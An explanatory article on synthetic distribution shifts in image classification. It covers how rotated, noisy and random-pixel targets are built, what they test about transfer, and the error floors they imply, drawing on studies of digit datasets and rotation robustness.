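# Synthetic distribution shifts as tests of transfer: rotated images, added noise, and targets of random pixels and random labels

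## What is a synthetic distribution shift, and how are rotated, noisy and random targets made?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it handles later. For example, a model trained on tissue slides from one hospital usually makes more errors on slides that another hospital stained differently. Researchers can study this effect by collecting new data from another place or time. They can also create a synthetic distribution shift by altering an existing dataset computationally, such as by rotating every image or adding noise to it.

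Synthetic shifts are useful because the experimenter controls them. The experimenter knows exactly what changed, so a failure on the altered copy points to something the model relied on. The experimenter also chooses how large the change is, up to using images of random pixels with randomly drawn labels. Such a dataset contains no pattern that would hold for new examples, so it shows what result a test gives when there is no such pattern to learn.

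Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022) used all of these alterations in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, a paper mainly about mathematical limits on the error of a model moved from one dataset to another. Some of their experiments use digit images from MNIST (about 60,000 handwritten digits), USPS (about 7,000 digits from American mail) and SVHN (about 70,000 house numbers cropped from street photographs). They converted all the images to greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels, with the digits 0 to 9 as labels, and trained a small four-layer convolutional network. They then made a rotated copy and a noisy copy of each dataset, and a set of random images with random labels.

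### Datasets, error and the parts that can shift

The standard way to reason about a dataset is as a sample. Behind it stands a joint distribution over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, which gives the probability of every possible pairing of an image with a label, and each example is one independent draw. The error, or risk, of a model $h$ on a distribution $D$ is the probability that it gives the wrong label to a fresh draw:

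$$R_D(h) = \Pr(h(X) \neq Y), \quad (X,Y) \sim D.$$

On a finite sample, the error is the share of examples the model labels wrongly. With ten equally common digits, random guessing gives an error of 90%, the chance level.

The source is the dataset that supplies the original training examples. The target is the dataset on which the experimenter then tests the model or trains it further. Since a joint distribution combines the frequencies of inputs, the frequencies of labels and the relation between them, a target can depart from its source in any of these:

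- The inputs change while the right label for any given input stays the same. This is covariate shift. Adding a little noise to digit images is close to a pure case.
- The label frequencies change while the images within each class stay the same, which is label shift. A target with twice as many 1s as the source would be an example.
- The relation between input and label changes, so that the same image calls for a different answer. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, call this concept shift.

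In practice, a change seldom fits only one of these categories. Rotating digits by angles up to 360 degrees changes the inputs and also their relation to the labels, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6. Random images with random labels replace the inputs and remove that relation entirely. They may also change the label frequencies, if some digits were more common than others in the source data.

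*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts found in practice, also records the domain each example came from, such as a hospital, a camera or a year. The training and test data are mixtures of these domains in different proportions. For a synthetic shift, the setting of the transformation, such as the rotation angle, can serve as the domain, but the experimenter chooses it.

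### What counts as synthetic

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines a shift as synthetic if it involves modifying existing images specifically to test robustness, and natural if the dataset relies only on unmodified images. Its examples of synthetic shifts include added noise, spatial transformations and adversarial examples, which are images altered on purpose to make a model fail. Most papers follow this definition in substance, though some word it differently. *LaF* (2022), a paper on choosing between trained models without labels, uses "artificial" instead of "synthetic". *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) treats computed corruptions of the ImageNet photographs as synthetic and a newly collected ImageNet test set as natural.

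Sicilia and colleagues use the terms differently. They call rotation and noise "natural shifts" because a person could imagine meeting such changes, and they reserve "unnatural" for the random data, which nobody would meet. By the common definition, all of their altered targets are synthetic because somebody computed the changes. "Natural shift" therefore refers to rotated and noisy copies in their digits study, but to newly collected photographs in Taori and colleagues' paper.

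Synthetic shifts are popular partly because they are cheaper to produce than natural ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) points out that a natural shift requires new samples and labels, while a computed corruption reuses existing ones. Experimenters can also apply the same change to any image at any strength. However, synthetic shifts are less realistic. According to Friedman and Chowers, the available datasets that let experimenters control the severity of the shift tend to have unrealistic images, while the severity is unknown in datasets with realistic images. Koh and colleagues likewise consider computed shifts useful for systematic study but not representative of the shifts that occur in deployment.

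The reuse of labels carries an assumption. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) gives a common formula for robustness to corruptions, taken from earlier work by Hendrycks and Dietterich:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\Pr\left(f(c(x)) = y\right)\right].$$

The formula computes the accuracy of the classifier $f$ on images $x$ altered by a corruption $c$, averaged over all corruptions in a set $C$. Because $y$ is the label of the original image, the formula assumes that every corruption is label-preserving, meaning that the original label is still correct afterwards. This assumption is safe for light noise but false for a 6 rotated by 180 degrees, where the formula counts an answer of "9" as a mistake.

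### Two tests that share the name "transfer"

Papers use the word transfer for two procedures, and a result from one need not hold for the other.

In the simpler procedure, the experimenter trains a model on the source and measures its error on the target without changing the model. Sicilia and colleagues do this in most of their experiments, using what they call the simple algorithm. They then try to predict the error gap, which is the absolute difference between the model's error on the source sample and on the target sample. Taori and colleagues also leave their models unchanged and compare accuracy on a standard test set with accuracy on a shifted one.

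The other procedure continues training on labelled target examples. Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, describe two ways to score it against a network that starts from random weights: by final performance on the target, or by the time training takes to converge. They use time. In their experiments, training accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, and they record the point where its rise begins to slow. Transfer has taken place if the network with earlier training reaches this point sooner than the one that starts from random weights.

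Experimenters also choose how much of the network to adapt to the target. Schneider, Ecker and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Generalization and Adaptation between Noisy Digit Datasets*, note that the usual options are to retrain all parameters or only those in the final layers. They adapted only the normalisation statistics and the simple rescaling steps inside the network, and still reached good performance on common digit datasets. A model that fails on a rotated or noisy target when left unchanged may therefore perform well after a small amount of further training.

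Unsupervised adaptation falls between these procedures. The training algorithm receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target images. Sicilia and colleagues also study an algorithm of this type on the digits. The missing target labels matter for the random target, because the algorithm cannot directly detect that those labels are meaningless.

### Making a rotated target

In the digits study, the target is the same sample with every image randomly rotated by up to 360 degrees. To make this target, a program has to do the following for each image.

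1. Draw an angle $\theta$ from the chosen range.
2. Take each pixel position $p$ in the new image and turn it back about the centre $m$ to find where it came from: $q = m + R(-\theta)(p - m)$, where $R(-\theta)$ is the rotation by $\theta$ in the opposite direction.
3. Read off a value at $q$. This point usually falls between pixels, so the program either copies the nearest pixel or averages the surrounding ones.
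4. If $q$ lies outside the original image, insert a fill value, usually black.
5. Attach the original label.

Steps 3 and 4 change more than the image's orientation. Averaging softens edges, which slightly blurs the digits because their strokes are only a few pixels thick in an image 28 pixels wide. Filling affects the corners, and at 45 degrees about 17% of the new square has no counterpart in the old one. A black fill is invisible on MNIST, where the background is already black, but on SVHN, where a photograph fills the frame, it produces four dark triangles that never occur in the source. A model that fails on rotated house numbers may be failing partly because of the triangles. Rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees avoid both side effects because every pixel lands exactly on another, so they are a useful check on results at other angles.

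The range of angles changes the kind of test more than anything else does. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) rotates images by 5, 10, 20 and 25 degrees, about the tilt of a carelessly placed sheet of paper. The digits study uses the full circle, which includes upside-down digits, and some of these no longer have a single correct reading.

The experimenter must also decide whether all images share one angle or each gets its own. With a shared angle, the target is the source in a new orientation, and a model trained further on it has to adapt to one consistent change. With a separate angle for each image, as in the digits study, the target contains a mix of orientations. Further training also depends on whether the program draws the angles once and stores the rotated images or draws new angles on each pass through the data, because redrawing gives the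 model new variants of each image.

### Making a noisy target

White noise is a set of random values, one per pixel, with an average of zero and no connection between neighbouring pixels. To make the target, a program takes each image, draws such a value for every pixel, usually from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, adds it, and keeps the label:

$$x' = x + \sigma\varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1) \text{ for each pixel}.$$

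The result often contains values below black or above white. Most programs then clip them to the permitted range.

The value of $\sigma$ sets the severity of the noise. The window-based detection paper uses 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a value of 0.1 gives light grain, while at 1 the typical disturbance is as large as the difference between black and white. Interpreting $\sigma$ also requires knowing the pixel scale. Many programs first divide pixel values by the dataset's standard deviation, roughly 0.31 for MNIST, so noise of 0.3 added after that step is only about 0.09 on the original scale. *LaF* describes the widely used alternative, in which each of fifteen corruption types has five fixed levels of severity.

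Clipping changes the noise on dark images. A black pixel cannot get darker, so only the positive half of the noise remains. This raises the average brightness of a black background by about $0.4\sigma$, or 0.12 when $\sigma$ is 0.3. The noisy MNIST target is therefore brighter overall as well as grainier. Noisy SVHN brightens much less because its backgrounds are mostly grey. As before, the experimenter may use one fixed noise pattern for all images or a fresh one for each. Without clipping, a fixed pattern adds the same values to every image, and a network could learn to subtract them with further training.

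The paper's appendix describes the images in the digits study as "blurred with random white noise" but gives no noise level. This probably means added noise, since blurring averages neighbouring pixels and removes fine grain. The appendix also doesn't specify the interpolation method or how the corners of the rotated images were filled. Anyone who wants to reproduce the targets would have to start with the released code. Until someone checks it, the noise results apply to one unknown noise level and do not show how much noise makes a model begin to fail.

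### Making a random target, and three meanings of "random pixels"

For each example in the random target, Sicilia and colleagues generate a 28 by 28 grid of random pixels and give it a random label. The label does not depend on the image, so no model can beat chance on new examples. Other papers use nearly the same words to describe different kinds of data.

The best-known source of such data is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which tested whether ordinary image networks could fit meaningless training sets. It mainly used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Yu and Guth used the same photographs ten years later, with random-pixel images as an alternative dataset for the initial training, so their random data served as the source rather than the target.

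| Work and term | How the pixels are made | What remains of the original images |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, "shuffled pixels" | One permutation of the pixel positions, the same for all training and test images | All the information, in scrambled positions |
| Zhang and colleagues, "random pixels" | A different permutation for each image | Each image's own collection of pixel values |
| Zhang and colleagues, "Gaussian" | Fresh draws from a normal distribution | The mean and variance of the whole dataset |
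| Sicilia and colleagues, "randomly generated pixels" | Fresh draws, distribution not given | The image size |
| Yu and Guth, "random pixels" | An independent uniform colour for each pixel, with values from 0 to 255 | The image size and the range of values |

Zhang and colleagues use "random pixels" inconsistently. In their introduction, the term also covers Gaussian noise, and the narrower meaning appears only in their list of experiments.

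A permuted photograph looks like static, but it has exactly the colours it had before. If it keeps its true label, some information about the class can survive: a permuted picture of an aeroplane may still contain a lot of sky blue, and a permuted 1 still has less ink than a permuted 0. With permuted images, there is certainly nothing to learn only if the labels are random too. Freshly drawn pixels carry no information about the class, but their average brightness can differ from that of real images. If the pixels are drawn uniformly from black (0) to white (1), a 28 by 28 image usually has an average brightness within about 0.01 of 0.5, while the average for MNIST is about 0.13. A program could then tell the random images from the digits by brightness alone. The Gaussian version of Zhang and colleagues prevents this by matching the mean and variance of the real data.

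A model can memorise a random dataset that is drawn once, one example at a time. Yu and Guth also tried drawing new random images on every pass, which leaves nothing to memorise. In another test, they kept the same images but drew new random labels on every pass, so the labels contradict those from the previous pass.

### When source and target share their images

The rotated and noisy targets in the digits study are altered copies of the source images. The study used every dataset whole for these targets, but split each dataset randomly in half for its other comparisons.

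When the shifted dataset is an altered copy of the original, the handwriting and label frequencies stay the same, and the experimenter can check image by image whether the rotation changed the answer. Two separately collected samples differ by accident as well as by design, since one may happen to contain more untidy 4s.

A target made by altering the source images is not independent of the source, because the network trained on the original of every target image. If the alteration is slight, the network may label a noisy copy correctly because it memorised the original, and the measured error will be lower than it would be on noisy digits it had never seen. The gap between source and target error is also hard to interpret, because the source error is a training error and can be close to zero for the same reason. The dependence also affects the study's guarantee on target error, which starts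 from a reference distribution over models that can be fitted to the source sample. Fitting it this way is valid if the target sample is independent of the source, and a rotated copy of the source is not. Altering held-out test images would avoid these problems and keep most of the benefit, as long as the experimenter compares the result with the error on the same images before the alteration.

### The random target as a negative control

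The random target serves as a negative control for tests of transfer. In laboratory work, a negative control is a condition in which the effect under study cannot occur. For example, a biologist testing a drug treats some cells with plain salt water, and if those cells also respond, the procedure is at fault. Similarly, if a model scores well above chance on a large set of new random examples, the likely explanation is a leak, such as examples duplicated between training and test data. A measure of transfer difficulty that rates the random target as easy has also failed, regardless of its results on rotated digits. Although no knowledge of the labels can carry over to the random target, training speed may still change. Yu and Guth found that initial training on random pixels can shorten later training.

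The underlying idea is much older than neural networks. In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), the statistician Ronald Fisher described a lady who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. She receives eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. Only one of the 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight is entirely right, so a guess has a 1 in 70 chance of success. The permutation test generalises this reasoning. A researcher computes a result with the true labels, then reassigns the labels at random many times and counts how often the recomputed result is at least as good. Zhang and colleagues present their method as a variant of this test, but instead of checking whether a real result stood out from chance, they checked whether a network could fit the scrambled labels at all.

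Chemists developed a similar check for models that predict a compound's activity from its structure. With a few dozen compounds and hundreds of candidate descriptors, some combination of descriptors will nearly always seem to fit. To test for this, chemists shuffle the measured activities among the compounds, repeat the whole model-building procedure, and compare the new fit with the original. Rücker, Rücker and Meringer examined this practice in *y-Randomization and Its Variants in QSPR/QSAR* (2007), including versions in which random numbers replace the descriptors, much as random pixels replace images.

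Shuffling the labels of real images is a stricter control than randomising both images and labels. It keeps the images and the label frequencies and removes only the relation between them, so any change in the outcome must come from losing that relation. Drawing new labels uniformly is a slightly weaker control when classes are unequal, because it also changes the label frequencies. Nearly 19% of SVHN's training images show a 1, so a model that always answers "1" has an error of about 81% after shuffling but 90% after uniform drawing. The random target in the digits study replaces both images and labels. A difficulty measure that gives it a high score may be responding only to the strange pixels, and could still give a low score to ordinary digits with meaningless labels.

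## What makes one shift realistic and another implausible?

Most people would accept a tilted digit as realistic and reject a square of static without needing a definition. Sicilia and colleagues relied on such everyday experience when they chose their alterations. The judgement combines three criteria:

- The original label is still correct for the altered input.
- Some rule still links the altered inputs to their labels, so a model could learn the task from target examples.
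- The altered input could occur where people use the model.

Some shifts meet only one or two of the three criteria, so the criteria are separate. A digit tilted by 10 degrees and the random target don't show this, because the digit meets all three and the target meets none.

### Shifts that meet only some of the criteria

An upside-down photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a photo application may rarely receive one. Whether the label stays correct depends on the task as well as the transformation. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022), which covers training on altered copies of images, recommends rotations of 1 to 30 degrees for most tasks. It treats mirror images as safe for ordinary objects but warns against flips and large rotations for digits and text. *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud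 APIs* (2018) repeats the textbook examples that mirroring turns a "b" into a "d" and a half turn makes a 6 into a 9.

Even a sideways shift can make one digit look like another. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) leaves rotations and horizontal shifts out of its SVHN training because an 8 pushed halfway out of the frame can look like a 3. The problem also affects some classes more than others. In *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021), a model that learned a separate range of rotations for each digit reached 97.49% accuracy on digits whose rotation depended on their class, compared with 96.90% for a model that used one range for all digits.

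A shift can change the correct label and still follow a rule that a model can learn. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) includes a task with pictures of two video-game characters, where the correct label depends on both the character and whether it is roughly upright or upside down. Rotating a picture by half a turn always changes its correct label in a predictable way.

The same can happen with digits. Suppose an experimenter turns every image by 180 degrees but keeps the labels, and every turned 6 looks like a 9 and vice versa. A model that reads upright digits perfectly would then mislabel all the 6s and 9s, for an error of 20% if the ten digits are equally common. A model trained further on the target could learn that the shape "9" now means 6 and make no errors on these classes. If the experimenter instead turns a random half of the images, the shape "9" means 6 half the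 time and 9 the other half, so a model can't reliably tell the two apart however long it trains.

Wrong labels can also occur in realistic data. Koh and colleagues describe wildlife cameras that take a burst of pictures when they detect motion. Some ecologists give every picture in a burst the same label, so an empty frame can be labeled with an animal that has already left. These errors limit the accuracy any model can reach.

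| Target | Is the original label correct? | Does a rule link image and label? | Could it occur in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits tilted by 10 degrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photographs turned upside down | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Every digit turned by 180 degrees | Not for most 6s and 9s | Yes | Yes, if someone scans forms upside down |
| Each digit turned by its own random angle | Not for some 6s and 9s | Yes, except for ambiguous 6s and 9s | Rarely |
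| Empty wildlife pictures labelled as animals | No | Partly | Yes |
| Random pixels with random labels | No | No | No |

### Deciding what could occur in use

The third criterion requires knowledge of the application. Koh and colleagues chose the shifts in their benchmark with experts from each field. They also required the tasks to be solvable, because no model can be expected to handle arbitrary shifts. They list training on MNIST and testing on SVHN as a shift that may be more drastic than those found in practice, even though the images in both datasets are unaltered. By that standard, tilting MNIST digits slightly is a more realistic shift than some of those between unaltered datasets in the digits study.

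Searching for the worst possible shift can also produce implausible data. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) examines shifts that change how often certain observations accompany a label. If an analyst allows every shift up to a certain size, even a moderate limit can allow combinations that would not occur. The paper instead proposes describing the shift with a few adjustable parameters and having experts narrow the range of those parameters until only plausible cases remain.

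Friedman and Chowers offer a formal definition based on the support of a distribution, which is the set of inputs that can occur under it. Both the training support and the shifted support must lie within a larger distribution of interest. The intensity of the shift is the share of the shifted support that the training data do not cover:

$$\mathcal{I} = 1 - \frac{|\text{supp}(p_{\text{train}}) \cap \text{supp}(p_{\text{shift}})|}{|\text{supp}(p_{\text{shift}})|}, \qquad 0 \leq \mathcal{I} < 1.$$

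Suppose, for simplicity, that only a digit's angle matters and that people tilt their digits by up to 15 degrees either way. Rotating digits through the full circle then gives an intensity of 1 − 30/360, or about 0.92. If the distribution of interest contains only digits, the definition excludes random pixels. But it also excludes turning every digit by 180 degrees, a task that a model could learn, because the old and new angles do not overlap and the intensity reaches 1. Friedman and Chowers themselves call the definition overly simplistic.

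### The error floor

Solvability is the easiest of the three criteria to express as a number. The error floor of a target is the lowest error any model could reach on it. Statisticians call this the Bayes error, and *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) describes it as a yardstick for judging other classifiers. The best classifier gives each input its most probable label, so it fails only when the true label is a less probable one:

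$$R^* = 1 - \mathbb{E}_X\left[\max_y \Pr(Y = y \mid X)\right].$$

*Probe Before You Preach* (2026), a paper on diagnosing algebra misconceptions, proves the corresponding result for a single input. If the most probable answer has probability $\pi_{\max}$, every classifier has an error of at least $1 - \pi_{\max}$, even if it chooses its answers partly at random.

The floor assumes full knowledge of the target distribution, which a model trained only on the source lacks. When every digit is upside down, the floor stays as low as it was for upright digits, but a model that reads upright digits perfectly misreads 20% of the upside-down ones. An error above the floor therefore shows a limit of the model or its training, and doesn't show that the alteration destroyed information.

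### The floor for rotated digits

Suppose each image is rotated by its own random angle from the full circle, and a 6 and a 9 have exactly the same shape apart from their orientation. After rotation, nobody could tell the two classes apart. If the ten digits are equally common, 20% of the images are 6s or 9s, and the best guess is wrong for half of them, so the overall error rate can't be expected to fall below 10%.

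If one of the two digits is more common, the best strategy is to name it every time. In the SVHN training set, about 7.8% of the images are 6s and about 6.4% are 9s. Always answering 6 would misclassify every 9, so the lowest possible error rate would be about 6.4%.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, give a general version of this calculation. They study models that must give the same answer to an image and all its transformed copies. Such a set of copies is an orbit. If an orbit contains images with different correct labels, the model can do no better than choose the label with the most probability. The probability of the remaining images is the orbit's total dissent:

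$$k(Gx) = \min_y \int_{Gx} p(z)\,\mathbb{1}(f(z) \neq y)\,dz.$$

Here $Gx$ is the orbit of image $x$, $p$ is the probability density of the images, and $f(z)$ is the correct label of image $z$. Adding up the total dissent of all orbits gives the lowest possible error. In an example from the paper, two images with different labels share an orbit and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. The model does best by choosing the label of the more probable image, which leaves an error of at least 0.3.

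The theorem concerns a restricted model on unrotated images, whereas the rotated target allows any model. The two floors are still the same if the angles are uniformly random, because the rotation then erases the original orientation. Even an unrestricted model can tell only which orbit the rotated image came from, so it has no more information than a model that ignores orientation. This argument leaves out the slight blurring and corner filling that rotation causes.

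Wang and colleagues tested their bound with a network whose output stays the same when an image is reflected or rotated by quarter turns. For printed digits, they calculated that confusing 6s and 9s would cause an error of at least 10%. The network's actual error was 7.5%, which is consistent with the theorem because the calculation assumed that a rotated 9 is identical to a 6, and in some fonts it is not. The network correctly identified 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s, instead of the predicted 50% of each.

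Handwritten 6s and 9s differ more, and on MNIST the same network identified 94% of the 6s and 95% of the 9s. Its overall error was 3.85%, against 1.79% for an ordinary network. That difference overstates the error caused by rotation, because much of it came from other digits that resemble each other when reflected, such as 2 and 5.

Models trained on rotated handwriting give a tighter estimate. The standard rotated MNIST dataset has 12,000 training images and 50,000 test images, according to *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019). *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs* (2017) reports a test error of 0.714% on it, and *Dense Steerable Filter CNNs for Exploiting Rotational Symmetry in Histology Images* (2020) reports 0.709% for a separate implementation of a similar network. A model can beat the floor only by luck in the sample, so the floor for this dataset is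 probably no higher than about 0.7%. Even if all the remaining errors were 6s and 9s, they would make up only about 3.5% of the images in those classes. Most handwritten 6s and 9s must therefore contain some clue other than orientation, such as a straighter stem on the 9.

Some methods still make poor use of these clues. *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* (2019) reports an error of 13% for a linear classifier on rotated 6s and 9s that kept their original labels. When each combination of digit and rotation had its own label, the error fell to 1.1%. The images contained enough information in both cases, so the 13% error came from the limits of a linear rule.

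Methods that group images without labels have similar trouble. In *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations* (2023), grouping accuracy on rotated MNIST rose significantly when the experimenters removed the 9s. By contrast, *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) found that turning 6s and 9s by 180 degrees reduced the consistency of one network's answers by only 2–3%. The paper suggests the network may use features that people find hard to see.

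### The floor for noisy images

Adding noise to an image usually leaves its correct label unchanged, but the more noise there is, the harder the label is to infer. In the simplest case, a program picks one of two fixed images, or templates, with equal probability and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. The classifier is given both templates and must identify which one the program picked.

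Let $d$ be the distance between the templates, meaning the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences. The floor follows in three steps:

1. Only noise along the line from one template to the other affects the decision. Noise in any other direction is equally likely under both templates.
2. The noise along this line is also normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, because independent noise of equal strength has the same spread in every direction.
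3. The best classifier chooses the nearer template. It fails when the noise moves the image more than $d/2$ towards the wrong one.

The lowest possible error is therefore

$$R^* = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, two templates that differ only in 100 pixels, each black in one template and white in the other, are a distance of 10 apart. Two randomly chosen MNIST images are about equally far apart.

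| Noise level $\sigma$ | Lowest possible error when $d = 10$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 3 in 10 million |
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 31% |

Even at $\sigma = 1$, an ideal classifier makes almost no errors, because it combines the weak evidence from 100 pixels. A model that fails on these templates at $\sigma = 1$ therefore fails at a noise level far below the one that would make them impossible to tell apart.

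The formula depends on its assumptions, and real digits depart from them in several ways:

- There are ten digits. With ten known templates at least $d$ apart, the error is at most nine times the figure for two. This gives an upper limit of about 6% at $\sigma = 2$ and still almost nothing at $\sigma = 1$.
- Some digits look more alike. At a distance of 5, the floor is already 0.6% at $\sigma = 1$ and about 11% at $\sigma = 2$.
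- Most programs clip the noisy values. This cannot add information, so it can only raise the floor or leave it unchanged. In the example with 100 differing pixels, the effect at $\sigma = 1$ is small. Even a classifier that only checks whether each pixel is lighter or darker than mid-grey has an error below 0.01%.
- People write the same digit in many ways. The classifier does not know the exact template, and some handwriting is ambiguous before anyone adds noise.

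*Bounds on the Bayes Error Given Moments* (2011) shows that also treating the images of each digit as a normal distribution can greatly underestimate the error floor for varied handwriting, because other distributions with the same means and covariances can have a much higher floor. The formula is therefore reliable for known templates, but the exact floor for noisy handwriting remains unknown.

Researchers can compare a network directly with an ideal classifier if they design the patterns themselves. *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some* (2019) makes this comparison with Poisson noise, which models random variation in particle counts. The ideal classifier was given every possible pattern and selected the most probable one without any training. The network matched its performance on some patterns but not others.

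For photographs, human performance gives a rough check on how much error is unavoidable. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), people classified 75% of photographs correctly at a noise level where the network VGG-16 classified only 44% correctly. The lowest achievable error rate at that noise level was therefore no higher than about 25%.

### The floor for the random target

Every model has an expected error of 90% on fresh random examples if the program draws the ten labels with equal probability. A measured error will still vary slightly around this value. On 10,000 fresh images, its standard deviation is

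$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10{,}000}} = 0.003,$$

or 0.3 percentage points. A result of 89.4% is two standard deviations below the expected value. About 2% of sound tests will fall below that mark by chance, so an experimenter who checks 100 models should expect around two such results. An error of 88.8% is four standard deviations below, which happens by chance about 3 times in 100,000. A result that low points to a leak. The threshold depends on the sample size. With only 1,000 images, the standard deviation is almost a full percentage point, and 88.8% would be unremarkable.

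### Separating strange images from meaningless labels

The random target changes both the images and the labels, so an experimenter can't attribute a failure on it to either change alone. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) model a shift as a change in how often attributes such as shape, colour or hospital occur, while the process that produces an image from its attributes stays the same. They test incorrect labels as a separate condition.

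Applied to the digits, this separation requires four combinations:

| | Labels follow a consistent rule | Labels are random |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | Ordinary digits | Digits with meaningless labels |
| Random patterns | Unfamiliar images with a learnable task | The random target |

Sicilia and colleagues tested ordinary digits and a target of random pixels with random labels, but not the other two combinations of images and labels. Testing real digits with random labels would isolate the effect of losing the rule that links images to labels, and testing random patterns labeled by a consistent rule would isolate the effect of unfamiliar images.

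The second of these is easy to build. A program can generate ten grids of random pixels, assign one digit to each, and produce examples by adding fresh noise to the grids. If the pixels are uniform between 0 and 1, two grids of 28 by 28 pixels are about 11.4 apart. By the noise formula, the error floor at $\sigma = 1$ is less than one in a million. A suitable model could therefore learn the task almost perfectly, even though the images look like static.

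Testing an unchanged digit classifier would not distinguish real images with random labels from random pixel grids with randomly assigned digits, because its expected error is 90% on both. Each grid accounts for a tenth of the examples, so an assignment that happens to match the classifier's answers on two grids would lower the error to about 80%. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with several assignments.

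After further training on labelled target examples, the error on fresh random patterns can fall almost to zero if their labels follow a consistent rule. If the labels are random, the error stays at 90%, whether the images are digits or static. An experimenter can then compare how quickly a network learns the patterns with a consistent rule, with and without earlier training on digits. Any difference must come from that earlier training, because the target and its rule are the same in both runs.

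## What does failure on rotated images show?

A classifier that does well on upright images but fails on rotated copies has usually learned features tied to the orientation of its training images. Common image networks are prone to this because their design gives them some tolerance to changes in position but none to changes in angle. Side effects of the rotation, such as dark corners, can also cause errors, so experimenters have to separate these from errors caused by the change in angle.

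### Why networks have to learn orientation

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. A filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products:

$$(w \star f)(p) = \sum_q w(q)\, f(p + q).$$

Here $f$ is the image, $w$ is the filter, $p$ is the position and $q$ runs over the filter's cells. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to an edge on the left of the image also responds to the same kind of edge on the right.

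Nothing similar holds for angles. Take a filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. On a vertical edge between black pixels (0) and white pixels (1), its response is 3. After a quarter turn the edge is horizontal, the left and right columns cover the same values, and the response is 0. For a rotation $R$, the general rule is

$$(w \star Rf)(p) = (R^{-1}w \star f)(R^{-1}p).$$

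Applying a filter to a rotated image gives the same values as applying the oppositely rotated filter to the original. The network can therefore treat both images alike only if it also contains the rotated filters and its later layers connect them correctly. It often has rotated filters for simple edges, since photographs contain edges in many directions. But later layers combine edges into larger parts, and in most training photographs of cars the wheels are at the bottom, so the network can reduce its training error without learning any other arrangement.

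Vision transformers also have to learn tolerance of rotation from their training images. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, uses the same weights to turn each patch into a list of numbers, and adds a code for the patch's position. A quarter turn rearranges the pixels inside each patch and moves the patches to new positions. Neither the shared weights nor the usual position codes compensate for these changes.

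### Small rotations chosen to cause errors

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested how far small rotations and shifts could lower the accuracy of standard convolutional networks. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tried 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts on every test image, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all 775.

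| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 31% |

The right-hand column reports the worst case, which counts an image as misread if any combination fails. It therefore doesn't mean that the CIFAR-10 network misreads 97% of slightly rotated photographs. If a network is right on 95% of the combinations for every image, its accuracy under a random combination is 95%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero, because every image has some combination that fails. With random transformations, Engstrom and colleagues found accuracy losses of up to 30%. The random figure is the better guide to ordinary use, while the worst-case figure matters if somebody is trying to fool the network.

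Training on randomly rotated and shifted copies largely solved the problem on MNIST but raised worst-case accuracy only slightly on the photographs. On ImageNet, a network trained this way reached 34%. The best model in the study reached 56% because it was trained on the hardest of ten random transformations of each image and, at test time, its predictions were decided by majority vote over several transformed copies.

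Adversarial attacks that change individual pixels usually follow the gradient, the direction in which the network's loss rises fastest. For rotations and shifts, this method often stopped at a minor peak in the loss and missed the most damaging rotation or shift. A network may therefore fail on an image rotated by 12 degrees, succeed at 15 and fail again at 20, even if its average accuracy declines smoothly as the angle grows.

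### Rotating the object instead of the image

Rotating a whole photograph also rotates the background. In 2021, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues introduced SI-Score, a test set that separates the object from its background, in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They cut 614 objects in 62 classes out of photographs and pasted them onto 867 nature backgrounds. Separate subsets vary the object's size, position and angle. In the rotation subset, the object is centred and appears at one of four sizes and one of 18 angles, from 1 to 341 degrees in steps of 20.

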